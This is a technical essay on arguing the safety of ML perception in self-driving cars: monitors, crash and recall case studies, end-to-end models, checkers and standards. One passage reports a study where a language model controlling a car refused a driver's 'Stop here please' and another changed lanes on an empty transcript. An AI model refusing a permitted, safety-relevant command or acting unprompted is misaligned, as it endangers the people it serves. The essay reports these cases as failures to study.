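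A check over time also can't notice the disappearance of a person whom the detector never reported. And it has to keep working when the car is stationary, as Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, found in San Francisco on 8 May 2025. An e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox vehicle and fell to the ground beside it, and the vehicle then began to move but did not touch the rider. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), explains that a vehicle that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could start moving without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it. Zoox considered such a loss of tracking highly unlikely at higher speeds.

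### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

A detector's output can be uncertain for two reasons that call for different responses. The image may not contain enough information, because a person is far away, half hidden or blurred by rain. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data won't remove it. Or the image may be clear but unlike any the network was trained on. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce.

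A single score doesn't separate the two. One common method is to run the network several times on the same image, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off, and to compare the scores. If *p* is the pedestrian score in each run, then

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

Suppose every run gives a score of 50%. The total is 0.25, all from the first term, which suggests that the image is ambiguous. Now suppose half of the runs give 95% and the other half 5%. The average score and the total are unchanged, but 0.20 of the total now comes from the second term. The scores conflict, which suggests that the network has not learned how to score such an image. In the first case, the car should slow down and wait for a better view. In the second, a better view may not help, so the car needs another sensor or a wider margin, and the developers should collect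 more images of that kind.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine both kinds of uncertainty with measurements of fog, rain, light and other conditions in a Bayesian network to calculate how far to trust a self-parking car's detector at that moment. They also used simulated drives to learn the limits within which the car is safe. Someone should review these limits, because two of the printed rules conflict. One excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h in certain light and fog, while the next allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same light and fog if the rain is not too heavy.

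Uncertainty estimates can fail to cover the errors that matter most. The detector assigns them only to objects it reports, so a person it misses completely may have no box and therefore no score.

### How much runtime monitors catch

Some monitors therefore check other signals for signs that the detector has missed something. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based aircraft landing, evaluates monitors by three quantities: safety gain, the share of dangerous images that the monitor rejects; residual hazard, the share of dangerous images that it lets through; and availability cost, the share of safe images that it wrongly rejects. Safety gain is not enough by itself, because a monitor that rejects every image would score perfectly on it and be useless.

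*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests a monitor on real lidar recordings from the public nuScenes dataset. The monitor uses summary statistics from inside the detector, such as the average and maximum activity of each group of units, over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. It is meant to flag every frame in which the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The detector missed at least one such road user in 918 of the 6,019 test frames.

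When the monitor was set to catch half of these frames, it also flagged 23.9% of the frames in which nothing was wrong. At two frames per second, that is a false alarm about every two and a half seconds. When it was set to catch 95%, it flagged 75.9% of the good frames, so about 18% of its alarms would be right, compared with 15% for random alarms. At 99%, every version the team tried flagged more than 90% of the good frames. A simpler monitor that relied on the detector's confidence did worse than chance, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top score.

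*EvoEye* (2026) reports on monitors that warn when a simulated car is heading for a collision. With a false-alarm target of 5%, its FusionMonitor detected 81.3% of the unsafe scenarios in one setting, and the competing SelfOracle detected 97.3%. Developers often try to suppress false alarms by acting only on repeated warnings, but FusionMonitor's detection rate fell to 34.7% when the test required ten warnings in a row.

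| Monitor | Dangerous cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Wang, simulated pedestrians | 29 of 31 runs | None in 100 runs |
| *EvoEye*'s FusionMonitor, one warning enough | 81.3% of scenarios | 5% target |
| The same, ten warnings in a row | 34.7% of scenarios | 5% target |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, moderate setting | 50% of frames | 23.9% of frames |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, sensitive setting | 95% of frames | 75.9% of frames |

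The rows are not directly comparable, because a run, a scenario and a frame are different units. Even so, the monitor with the hardest task, finding any missed object in real recordings, has by far the worst results. Yatbaz and colleagues present theirs as a lightweight additional signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. It might be more useful for choosing which recordings people should review, since a false alarm there would take up a few minutes of someone's time rather than trigger an emergency stop.

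A monitor that reads the detector's internal activity may share its blind spots. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore uses a foundation model, a large network trained on much broader data, to catch cases where the detector misses a person but its own signals look normal. This is another form of redundancy, so β matters as much for monitors as for sensors.

Checks for unfamiliar inputs have a related problem, because the detector may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and miss someone in a scene that looks ordinary. Czarnecki's examples of unfamiliar inputs include a new shape of car, a pedestrian in an unusual pose and flies splattered on the lidar, and the detector may handle all of them correctly. Safety also depends on how the car responds to the warning. SMIRK's check made the car ignore whatever it rejected, including a construction worker. A car that slows down for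 unfamiliar objects errs on the side of safety, but it brakes needlessly more often.

If a monitor caught 95% of dangerous misses with few false alarms, and the car always reacted in time, the harm would fall by a factor of 20. That would be well worth having, but it is far less than the factor of 100,000 in BMW's example.

### What the car does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the car has something safer to do. Yang and Wang list three kinds of response: a controlled stop, a switch to a backup system, and continuing more cautiously, for example at a lower speed and with a longer following distance. In Czarnecki's design, the main channel drives the car, and a second channel can do little more than bring it to safety. Each channel has its own monitor, and the design aims to prevent any single failure from disabling both channels.

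Czarnecki also describes a restricted operational domain, a temporary, smaller version of the ODD. For instance, if dirt covers one camera, the car might continue at 30 km/h and avoid unprotected turns. This is often better than stopping, because a detector that fails at 50 km/h may have enough time to work at 30.

Stopping can itself be dangerous on a motorway or a railway crossing, and it can block other people. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), it drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was hurt, but the car had stopped among firefighters, and Zoox's filing lists impeding first responders as a risk. A fallback also needs perception, if only to choose where to stop, so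 smoke that hides a hazard may also prevent the vehicle from finding a safe way out.

### Which premise failed in Tempe

The Uber vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 had some version of most of these measures. It carried radar, lidar and cameras, its software tracked objects over time, and it had an emergency routine and a human operator. The system detected the woman in good time and tracked her until the impact. The crash suggests that adding layers of protection does not by itself make a system safe.

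Two premises of the Bosch argument were false. The label for the woman kept changing although she was walking steadily, which contradicts G4, the claim about uniform behaviour. A1, the assumption about the operating profile, was also wrong because the design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Such people were not rare. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians in a day along about 500 feet of that road, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

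The changing label led to a woman's death because the prediction step depended on it. The software fused data from the three sensors into one label for each object, so the sensors were not independent channels. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history. It also treated her as a new object when lidar first detected her, 0.4 seconds after radar had. A plausibility check would treat a contradiction between frames as a warning, but this software discarded the evidence that could have resolved it. Had it kept the history, it could have weighed several seconds of her sideways movement against its assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane.

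The emergency routine also did little to limit the harm. By the NTSB's speed figures, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the crash. Police found that the SUV could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, enough to stop in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but with a delay of 0.2 seconds the speed at impact would have been about 14 mph instead of 39 mph. Uber's limits on automatic braking ruled this out. The software waited one second, and even then it did not brake hard, because the design reserved hard braking for collisions that it could still prevent. It sounded an alarm for the operator with 0.2 seconds left.

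The SUV also had a separate emergency brake, built by Volvo, which could detect pedestrians. It was the most independent channel in the car, but the engineers had switched it off because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have confused each other, and because the brake module had no way to decide between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

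The operator was the last safeguard. Uber had earlier removed the second person from its test cars, and it rarely checked the recordings of its operators. During this trip the operator looked down at the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, so this safeguard was weak for the whole drive without anyone at the company knowing.

So the decisive failure was in the premise that other measures would catch perception errors. Those measures existed, but each depended on the same label, the same wish to avoid false alarms, or a person whom nobody was checking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reports that the company told the NTSB its new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. That is plausible, but the engineers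 changed the software already knowing which case it had to handle.

### Watching the assumptions after release

Developers can't list every case before release, so they have to continue the safety argument while the cars are on the road, a period that ISO/PAS 8800 also covers. In the University of York post, Burton wanted field monitoring to show whether the safety case accurately reflects how the system performs. This requires measurements tied to particular claims, called safety performance indicators. Engineers give each indicator a limit beyond which the claim is in doubt.

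Suppose the safety case assumes that a car loses track of a nearby person for more than half a second, and then finds them again, at most 10 times per million kilometres on average. A new release does this 25 times in its first million kilometres. If the assumption were true, the chance of at least 25 lapses would be about one in 20,000, so the company should act at once, even though nobody has been hurt. Crash counts over the same distance would probably not reveal the problem.

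Waymo's school-bus fault shows how quickly monitoring and updates can correct an error. The company released the faulty software widely in mid-September 2025. According to the filing with NHTSA, field monitoring identified the first known event on 22 September, three days before the first police citation. Engineers found the cause in October, and the update began on 5 November. Although the monitoring worked, the cars carried the fault for about seven weeks after the rollout. The NTSB is investigating further school-bus incidents in Austin from January 2026, after the update began.

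Indicators for perception can't count the objects that every channel missed, because a fleet has no labels. Engineers can look for people whom the detector found late, or whom only one sensor found. Take a million objects and the two channels from before. If their misses are independent, each channel will find about 999 objects that the other missed, and both will miss one. If 5% of misses share a cause, each will find about 949 that the other missed, and both will miss 51. The company sees only the disagreements, which are nearly the same in the two cases. Without an outside check, such as people reviewing a random sample of video, it can't tell whether both channels missed one object or 51.

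Assumptions can also become false without any change to the software. Cameras slip out of alignment, new kinds of vehicles appear, and a company expands into a city where people dress for colder weather. A team can compare the inputs cars receive each month with the training data. A difference may not affect safety, but it is a reason to measure the miss rate again on newly labelled images.

Engineers usually respond to a weakness by retraining the network, which can create a new one. Suppose an old network misses 1,000 of 100,000 test pedestrians and a new one misses 800. The new network may detect 400 people the old one missed but miss 200 the old one detected. If most of those 200 use wheelchairs, the car has become more dangerous for wheelchair users even though the average has improved. The Bosch paper's rule that an update must safely handle every situation the old version handled safely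 would forbid this update. Applied to single frames, the rule would also forbid almost every other update. Comparing the versions encounter by encounter is more sensible, with new misses allowed only where they are too brief or too distant to matter.

Before giving the new version control, a company can also run it in the background in cars on the road and record where it disagrees with the old version. Czarnecki lists this as shadow testing. It reveals new misses at no risk to the public, but it doesn't show how the car would have behaved after them, because the old version is still driving.

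### A recall over construction zones

In July 2026 Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, "and/or" because of "failing to recognize the construction zone". Perception is one of the two named causes, but the filing does not list how many events each accounts for.

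On 11 April one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars were warned of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The company restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to recall the cars, and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

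Human drivers also enter closed lanes by mistake, but seven from the same company rarely do so on the same day. All cars in a fleet run the same software, so a gap in it is a common cause of error for thousands of vehicles, and a single row of cones can expose it repeatedly. Shared software also makes repairs fast, since one update reaches every car within days, but a fast repair is not necessarily complete. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November after some had entered closed freeway lanes. The cause may have been different, but passengers would have experienced much the same failure.

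### Learning from harm

A critic can object that field monitoring means learning from injuries, because the company releases a car it knows is imperfect, waits for something to go wrong, and then improves the software. The people at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to take part, such as the woman in Tempe, who was killed before Uber improved its software.

Good indicators can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt if the fault causes many harmless events for each harmful one. Waymo knew of no collision from the school-bus fault, and Zoox knew of no injury in the smoke. Indicators don't give this warning for a rare miss that is dangerous the first time, such as a child whom no sensor detects. Someone also has to check them. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash, and the software must have reclassified many objects on the way. Counting label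 changes for objects near the car's path would probably have exposed the problem before anyone was hurt.

Another reply is that the company can limit the harm from each error it learns from. It can begin with few cars, low speeds and good weather, and expand the operational design domain only as the evidence grows. Human driving has no comparable limit, and every new driver repeats old mistakes, whereas an error has to be corrected only once for a whole fleet, provided that the next update doesn't undo the correction. However, this argument is about averages, and it justifies exposing the public only if the expected risk was already acceptable on the day of release. The company therefore needs a defensible estimate of that risk before release, even though monitoring can later show that the estimate was wrong.

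## Driving systems without a separate perception component

The Bosch argument depends on a detector whose misses engineers can count. Many newer driving systems have no such detector, or have one but can drive without its output.

### From sensor data to a path

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands or into a trajectory (the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds). Developers typically train it on recordings of human driving. Training works as it does for a detector, except that the loss measures how far the network's trajectory is from the driver's. Nobody has to label pedestrians in the recordings, and if the network learns to slow down for them, it does so by imitating the drivers.

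*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes such systems as simpler than modular ones but hard to interpret. They can also avoid a weakness of modular designs that contributed to the Tempe crash, where the prediction step depended on a changing label. A network trained as a whole can pass on whatever information about a pedestrian helps predict her path. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

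The term "end-to-end" causes confusion because it can describe either a way of training or an architecture. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in the same article that a company can train several modules together while keeping them separate. One of those modules may well output detected objects.

A vision-language-action model also handles language, so it can take an instruction from a passenger and explain its manoeuvres in words. Developers usually start with a network already trained on text and images, and train it further to drive. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that such models may report objects that aren't there or misread a traffic situation, so that the car brakes unnecessarily or fails to detect a pedestrian. The model's explanations are weak evidence, because they are outputs of the same network. A model could explain that it is slowing for a pedestrian when it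 is responding to the brake lights ahead, and then fail to slow for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead.

### Which systems use them

The Chinese column *物理AI重塑智驾* (巨潮WAVE, 2026) reports that Tesla moved its driver-assistance system to a single network in March 2024, replacing 300,000 lines of hand-written code. It also reports that single-network and vision-language-action systems reached Chinese production cars mainly in 2025 and 2026. Tesla's network can still produce a list of objects on request, but Merritt, summarising a company talk, reports that these outputs help with debugging and don't drive the car.

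The British company Wayve also uses a single network. In September 2026 it announced rides with Uber in London, supervised by a person behind the wheel (Wayve, 2026). Just Auto reports that Nissan plans to put Wayve's software into mass-produced cars, starting in Japan in the 2027 fiscal year. Nissan's prototypes also carry a separate lidar-based perception system, according to S&P Global's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes*.

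NVIDIA runs two complete systems side by side. One has conventional, safety-certified perception and planning, and the other uses a vision-language-action model called Alpamayo. The software debuts in a Mercedes-Benz whose driver must supervise it. The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Alpamayo for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, but *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the project will begin with data collection in Madrid in 2027.

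Waymo's driverless cars fall between systems with a separate perception component and systems without one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that still outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout.

### What the argument loses

In 2017, Salay and colleagues advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end use of machine learning. They were concerned about unstable internal structure and warned that an end-to-end network can need exponentially more training data than a programmed architecture. In the same year, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann noted that measurable requirements become harder to write as the scope of a learned function widens. Industry has since ignored the advice, but the reasons for it are still good.

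A detector's requirements can specify a distance and a miss rate. The obvious requirements for the whole driving task are abstract, such as "avoid collisions", and it is hard to judge a single output right or wrong against them. A car approaching a cyclist can wait behind her or pass with a wide gap, but a recording of a human driver shows only one of these. Distance from the recorded path is a poor substitute for that judgement, because a 50-centimetre error is harmless on an empty road but could kill a cyclist the car is passing.

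Recorded images are also less useful for testing. A detector's output doesn't change the next image in a recording, but a car that takes a different path would capture different images from then on. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) points out that traffic in a replayed recording doesn't react to the car. The team therefore needs a simulator in which traffic does react, and has to argue that the simulator is realistic.

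If an end-to-end car drives towards a pedestrian, engineers can't tell from the trajectory alone whether the network failed to detect her or predicted that she would stop. In Tempe, investigators could tell the difference because the software had recorded a label and a predicted path for the pedestrian. Without such records, engineers can't measure ISCaP's misperception rate and can measure only how often a scenario ends in a crash.

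This makes low failure rates much harder to demonstrate. BMW's engineers could test camera, radar and lidar separately, but if one network combines all three, they have to test the combination. For the partly blocked lane, that would take about 6 million encounters without a failure.

Some premises still apply in a weaker form. The training data still have to reflect the environment (G2), and the network still has to run in the car as it did on the training computer (G5). Uniform behaviour (G4) is harder to define, because two nearly identical images should normally lead to similar trajectories unless a traffic light has turned red between them.

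### A safety case for SimLingo

SimLingo is a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator and accepts instructions in ordinary language. Yu and colleagues argue that such instructions create a new kind of hazard. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse when somebody is behind it, and the car might obey.

Their method, RAISE, starts with an ordinary hazard analysis. They list five functions that SimLingo should perform, such as reaching its destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking or being at an intersection. They then work out what could happen if each function failed in each situation. They also add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the model follows a harmless instruction, because a car that rejected every instruction would be useless.

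This analysis leads to two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting adequate ones. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation until the resulting claims are small enough to support with evidence. The method is to search the system's existing documentation and outputs for that evidence. The top claim, that SimLingo is safe enough to use, applies only in the simulator, with a camera as the sensor and other road users behaving randomly.

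The patterns are a sensible way to organise a hazard that earlier safety cases didn't have to consider. But whether "reverse" is a dangerous instruction depends on who is behind the car, so the claim about rejecting instructions depends on perception. The case's goal for perception is that SimLingo can properly process information from the camera. The Bosch argument needed five sub-claims for a much narrower function and still left gaps. The goals are also worded as "is able to", with no permitted failure rate. One reason Yu and colleagues give for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points, which matter only in a simulator's scoring system.

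They plan to extend the patterns to ambiguous or malicious instructions, inconsistent perception and uncertainty. For now, the case shows how to structure an argument about instructions, but most of the work needed to show that the car drives safely still has to be done.

### Language models that take spoken commands

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined a simpler design in which a general-purpose language model controls a car through a few fixed scripts. In Talk2Drive, the open-source system they used, speech-recognition software transcribes what the driver says, the language model chooses a script such as "stop" or "change lane left", and the car runs it. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models on a laptop, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking.

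| Model | Mean time from speech to script | Longest time | Agreement with a keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in the fastest model's average time and almost 1.5 kilometres in the longest time. The last column does not measure accuracy. The keyword rule and all four models responded to "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left.

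Individual failures are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. In another run, the speech software returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 still chose to change lanes to the left. Thirty commands are too few to show how often such failures happen, and Feakins and colleagues present them only as proof that they are possible.

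Feakins and colleagues then tried to write a safety argument against delayed steering, with one branch for each of two causes. They used ISO 21448 for latency and ISO/PAS 8800 for value misalignment. ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and the expected human intent, but they found only a few short sections on it. Both branches remained incomplete, because the response times were too long for safe steering and it was unclear how a monitor for misaligned behaviour would work. Carmakers also have little control over how another company trained a general-purpose model.

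However, a carmaker could address the refusal to stop without a theory of human values, by requiring that every request to stop lead to a safe stop within a set time, and testing for it. The concept of alignment is more useful for requests that nobody anticipated.

The latency result also applies mainly to designs in which a large model controls the car directly. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for this, so it uses one for hints about unusual scenes and a faster network for immediate reactions. NVIDIA shrinks its largest Alpamayo model from 34 billion parameters to about 2 billion for use in cars, according to a Japanese conference report, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版, 2026). General-purpose models have improved since the Talk2Drive test, but not enough to drive normally. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026) describes a test in which researchers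 had several of the newest models steer a rented Toyota around traffic cones, and the car moved in short lurches.

### Requiring a list of objects

One response is to require the network to report objects even if it could drive without doing so. Waymo has the strongest case for this. Its engineers know what was in the scene, so they can separately test the module that reports objects. Waymo also uses the reports to check planned trajectories while the car is driving, to run simulations efficiently and to give the model feedback in training. With object reports available, most of the evidence in the Bosch argument becomes usable again.

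Producing the list of objects takes extra labelling and computing, and the list may not determine how the car drives. Waymo's modules also pass each other learned numerical representations that have no fixed human meaning. Suppose the list omits one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car fails to yield to one in 1,000 of those on the list. The car then fails about 11 times in 10,000 encounters, and a test of the list would reveal only one of those failures. Tesla's list is even weaker evidence if the car doesn't use it to drive. A team that relies on a list should therefore also measure how often the car responds correctly to the objects on it.

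*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a similar compromise, a network trained end to end but built from modules that engineers can interpret and debug. It still predicts that current methods of assuring modules will reach their limits in fully autonomous driving.

### Arguing from the behaviour of the whole car

A company can instead argue from how the car behaves rather than from what happens inside the network. The company then measures what actually hurts people, and engineers can replace the network without having to reinterpret every claim about its parts.

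Chen and colleagues apply their framework to Wayve's single-network system. They replace the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and add a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. They divide the argument by stages of development, not by software components. There are 15 stages with ten subcases each, so a full safety case has at least 150 subcases.

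This structure works for any architecture, but the published parts are mostly about process. For example, the evidence that the testers are suitable is their résumés and a check of their qualifications. None of the three parts contains a test result for the car. Chen and colleagues accept that their criteria for judging evidence are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence. The side claim about complete requirements also has the same problem as the missing specification of a pedestrian, except that the specification would now have to cover everything a driver does.

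The behavioural evidence has to come from simulation or from a great many miles of driving. Supervised driving, as in London, is a safer way to collect these miles than driverless service, but when the supervisor brakes, engineers have to judge whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

### Putting a checker around the model

The remaining response is to treat the driving model as untrustworthy and limit what it can do. Salay and colleagues suggested in 2017 that engineers define an envelope of known safe behaviour and let a learned component choose only within it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a high-performance controller drives, a monitor checks whether it can safely continue, and a simpler, safer controller takes over if it can't.

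*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested this in CARLA by hiding an obstacle in the lane from the learned driving system, which hit it in every run. With an independent safety layer, the car braked but then stood still until the test ended, without completing the route. In a separate test, the safety layer could also send constraints to the planner early enough for it to find another path, and the car completed a significant fraction of the routes.

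The strongest reason to use a checker is that its task can be much narrower than driving. It only has to establish that the planned path is free of obstacles and that the car can stop in time, without interpreting a police officer's gestures, for example. Engineers can write measurable requirements for that task, and the driving model can change every month without invalidating the safety argument for the checker.

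However, the checker has to perceive the road too. The monitor in *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) hands control to a planner that receives the true position of every road user from the simulator, information no real car has. The monitor also checks mainly whether the planned path fits the navigation command, so a car going straight on as instructed could hit a pedestrian without triggering it. If a checker takes its list of objects from the model it is checking, it will miss anyone the model misses.

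A narrow checker also can't catch every kind of dangerous behaviour. Waymo wants its checker to enforce traffic laws as well as physical limits, and built it partly with AI, so the checker needs its own safety argument. In December 2025 the company described a separate layer that verifies trajectories, yet the school-bus incidents in Austin followed in January.

For cars without a human driver, a checker still seems the most promising of the three responses, provided it has its own sensors or at least its own perception software. NVIDIA's conventional system can serve as the checker, since another layer chooses between its trajectory and Alpamayo's. Most of the Bosch argument applies to such a checker, because engineers again need permitted miss rates, representative data and evidence about shared causes of error.

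## The standards missing in 2018 and their successors

A carmaker that puts a checker around its driving model still has to argue that the checker's own perception is good enough. When Burton wrote his blog post in November 2018, there was almost no official guidance on how to do this. Several committees have since published or begun documents on the subject, and one of them, ISO/PAS 8800, is devoted to AI in road vehicles.

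### What existed in November 2018

ISO published the second edition of ISO 26262 in December 2018, a month after Burton's post. It extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles and added guidance on semiconductors, but did not cover machine learning.

In 2018, ISO 21448, the standard on harm that occurs without a malfunction, existed only as a draft of a preliminary version, ISO/PAS 21448, which came out in January 2019. That version was mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, where a person still drives or watches the road. Developers of more automated cars could use it too, with the caveat that they might need additional measures. It therefore gave teams building driverless cars little help in preventing such harm.

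In 2018, no standard covered the safety case of an autonomous vehicle. The American standards organisation UL published the first one, UL 4600, in April 2020. In aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE did not set up their joint committee on machine learning until 2019.

Other industries were no further ahead. ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety in industrial equipment. As late as January 2024, the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, noted that mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

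### What committees have written since

The new documents differ in status. A technical report (TR) provides information but no requirements. A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements, but is for subjects that are still developing. A publicly available specification (PAS) can also contain requirements, and a committee can publish it sooner than a full International Standard because it needs less agreement. ISO must convert a PAS into another kind of document or withdraw it within six years. All of the new documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

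| Document | Scope | November 2018 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in road vehicles | Second edition a month away | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies in road vehicles | Draft PAS, mainly for driver assistance | Full standard, 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | No document | First edition 2020, third edition 2023 |
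| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | No document | Technical report, January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, in several parts | No document | Part 3 at committee-draft stage in April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | No document | First edition December 2024, marked for revision February 2026 |
| ISO 8800 series | Successor to ISO/PAS 8800 | No document | Parts 1 and 2 registered as projects, October 2026 |
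| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and validation of automated driving systems | No document | Technical specification, 2025 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft and ground systems | No joint committee | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |

The full version of ISO 21448 covers driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5 and has an annex on the implications of machine learning. ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated driving system, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems.

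UL 4600 is the closest of these to what Burton asked for, because its subject is the safety case. It lists topics for a safety case to address, marks some as mandatory and others as recommended, and adds common pitfalls. It sets no pass mark for how well a vehicle must drive and doesn't prescribe a technology. The lists can remind a team of causes of error it has forgotten, such as mislabelled data, although they can have gaps too.

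### Three classes of AI technology

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI in two ways. The usage level describes what the AI does, for instance whether it makes decisions in a safety function or only helps engineers develop one. The technology class describes how far existing safety standards apply to it:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the system the properties it needs.
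- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody can identify a sufficient set of additional methods.

A small model that estimates the temperature of a brake disc from speed, pressure and time might belong in Class I, because physicists understand the relationship and an engineer can check the model against it. ISO/IEC contrast this with cases where no scientific model of the underlying behaviour exists, so the learned model may be neither transparent nor complete. A pedestrian detector is such a case, so it belongs in Class II at best. Anyone who argues for its safety from first principles is in effect arguing that it belongs in Class II rather than Class III.

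For technology outside Class I, the report divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. Engineers choose the properties that matter at each stage and derive acceptance criteria for them. This approach is closer to AMLAS than to ISO 26262, since the team has to justify its own criteria.

TR 5469's basis in IEC 61508 limits how well it fits cars. IEC 61508 separates a machine from the safety function that guards it, as with a factory press and a light barrier that stops the press when somebody reaches in. TR 5469 covers AI inside the guard and conventional guards around AI-controlled machines, but offers no method for using AI to make the machine inherently safe. This scheme suits a checker that can stop the car, but it suits the main driving system less well because that system uses the same detector to steer past people and to protect them from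 the car.

ISO/IEC also warn against continuous learning. Each new batch of data mostly contains common situations, so further training can make a model worse at handling rare but real ones. The model's behaviour also gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. The Bosch argument of 2017 avoided this second problem by giving every car the same frozen network, but a company that retrains on fleet data still risks making its model worse at handling rare situations.

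A joint working group of AI and functional-safety specialists is now turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, according to the British standards body BSI. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

Aviation has taken longer. Seven years after the joint committee formed, its main standard is still a draft, and the target date has slipped from June to 31 December 2026. The committee published a statement of concerns about existing standards in its second year and a taxonomy in 2024. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's official page, lists a meeting for 7 December and several supporting reports for June 2027, including one on use cases and one on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

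### ISO/PAS 8800 from requirements to operation

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is 172 pages long. Burton convened the working group that wrote it. It applies to safety-related systems with AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

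The document's model of how errors arise traces a chain from classes of root cause to a wrong output and its effect on safety. Engineers use the model to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. This is the Bosch strategy of arguing over the causes of functional insufficiencies, now part of an ISO document.

Suppose a detector will miss people half hidden by parked cars because the labellers will skip them. The 2017 list of causes did not include labels. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers first refine the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis has assigned to the AI system. They define the range of inputs the detector must handle, including, in this case, how much of a person is visible. They then limit its output errors and choose metrics and thresholds, such as a maximum length for any run of misses.

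Next they select a model type and an architecture. An annex of about 15 pages describes measures they could use at this stage. In this example, they might add a radar channel that doesn't depend on the labels.

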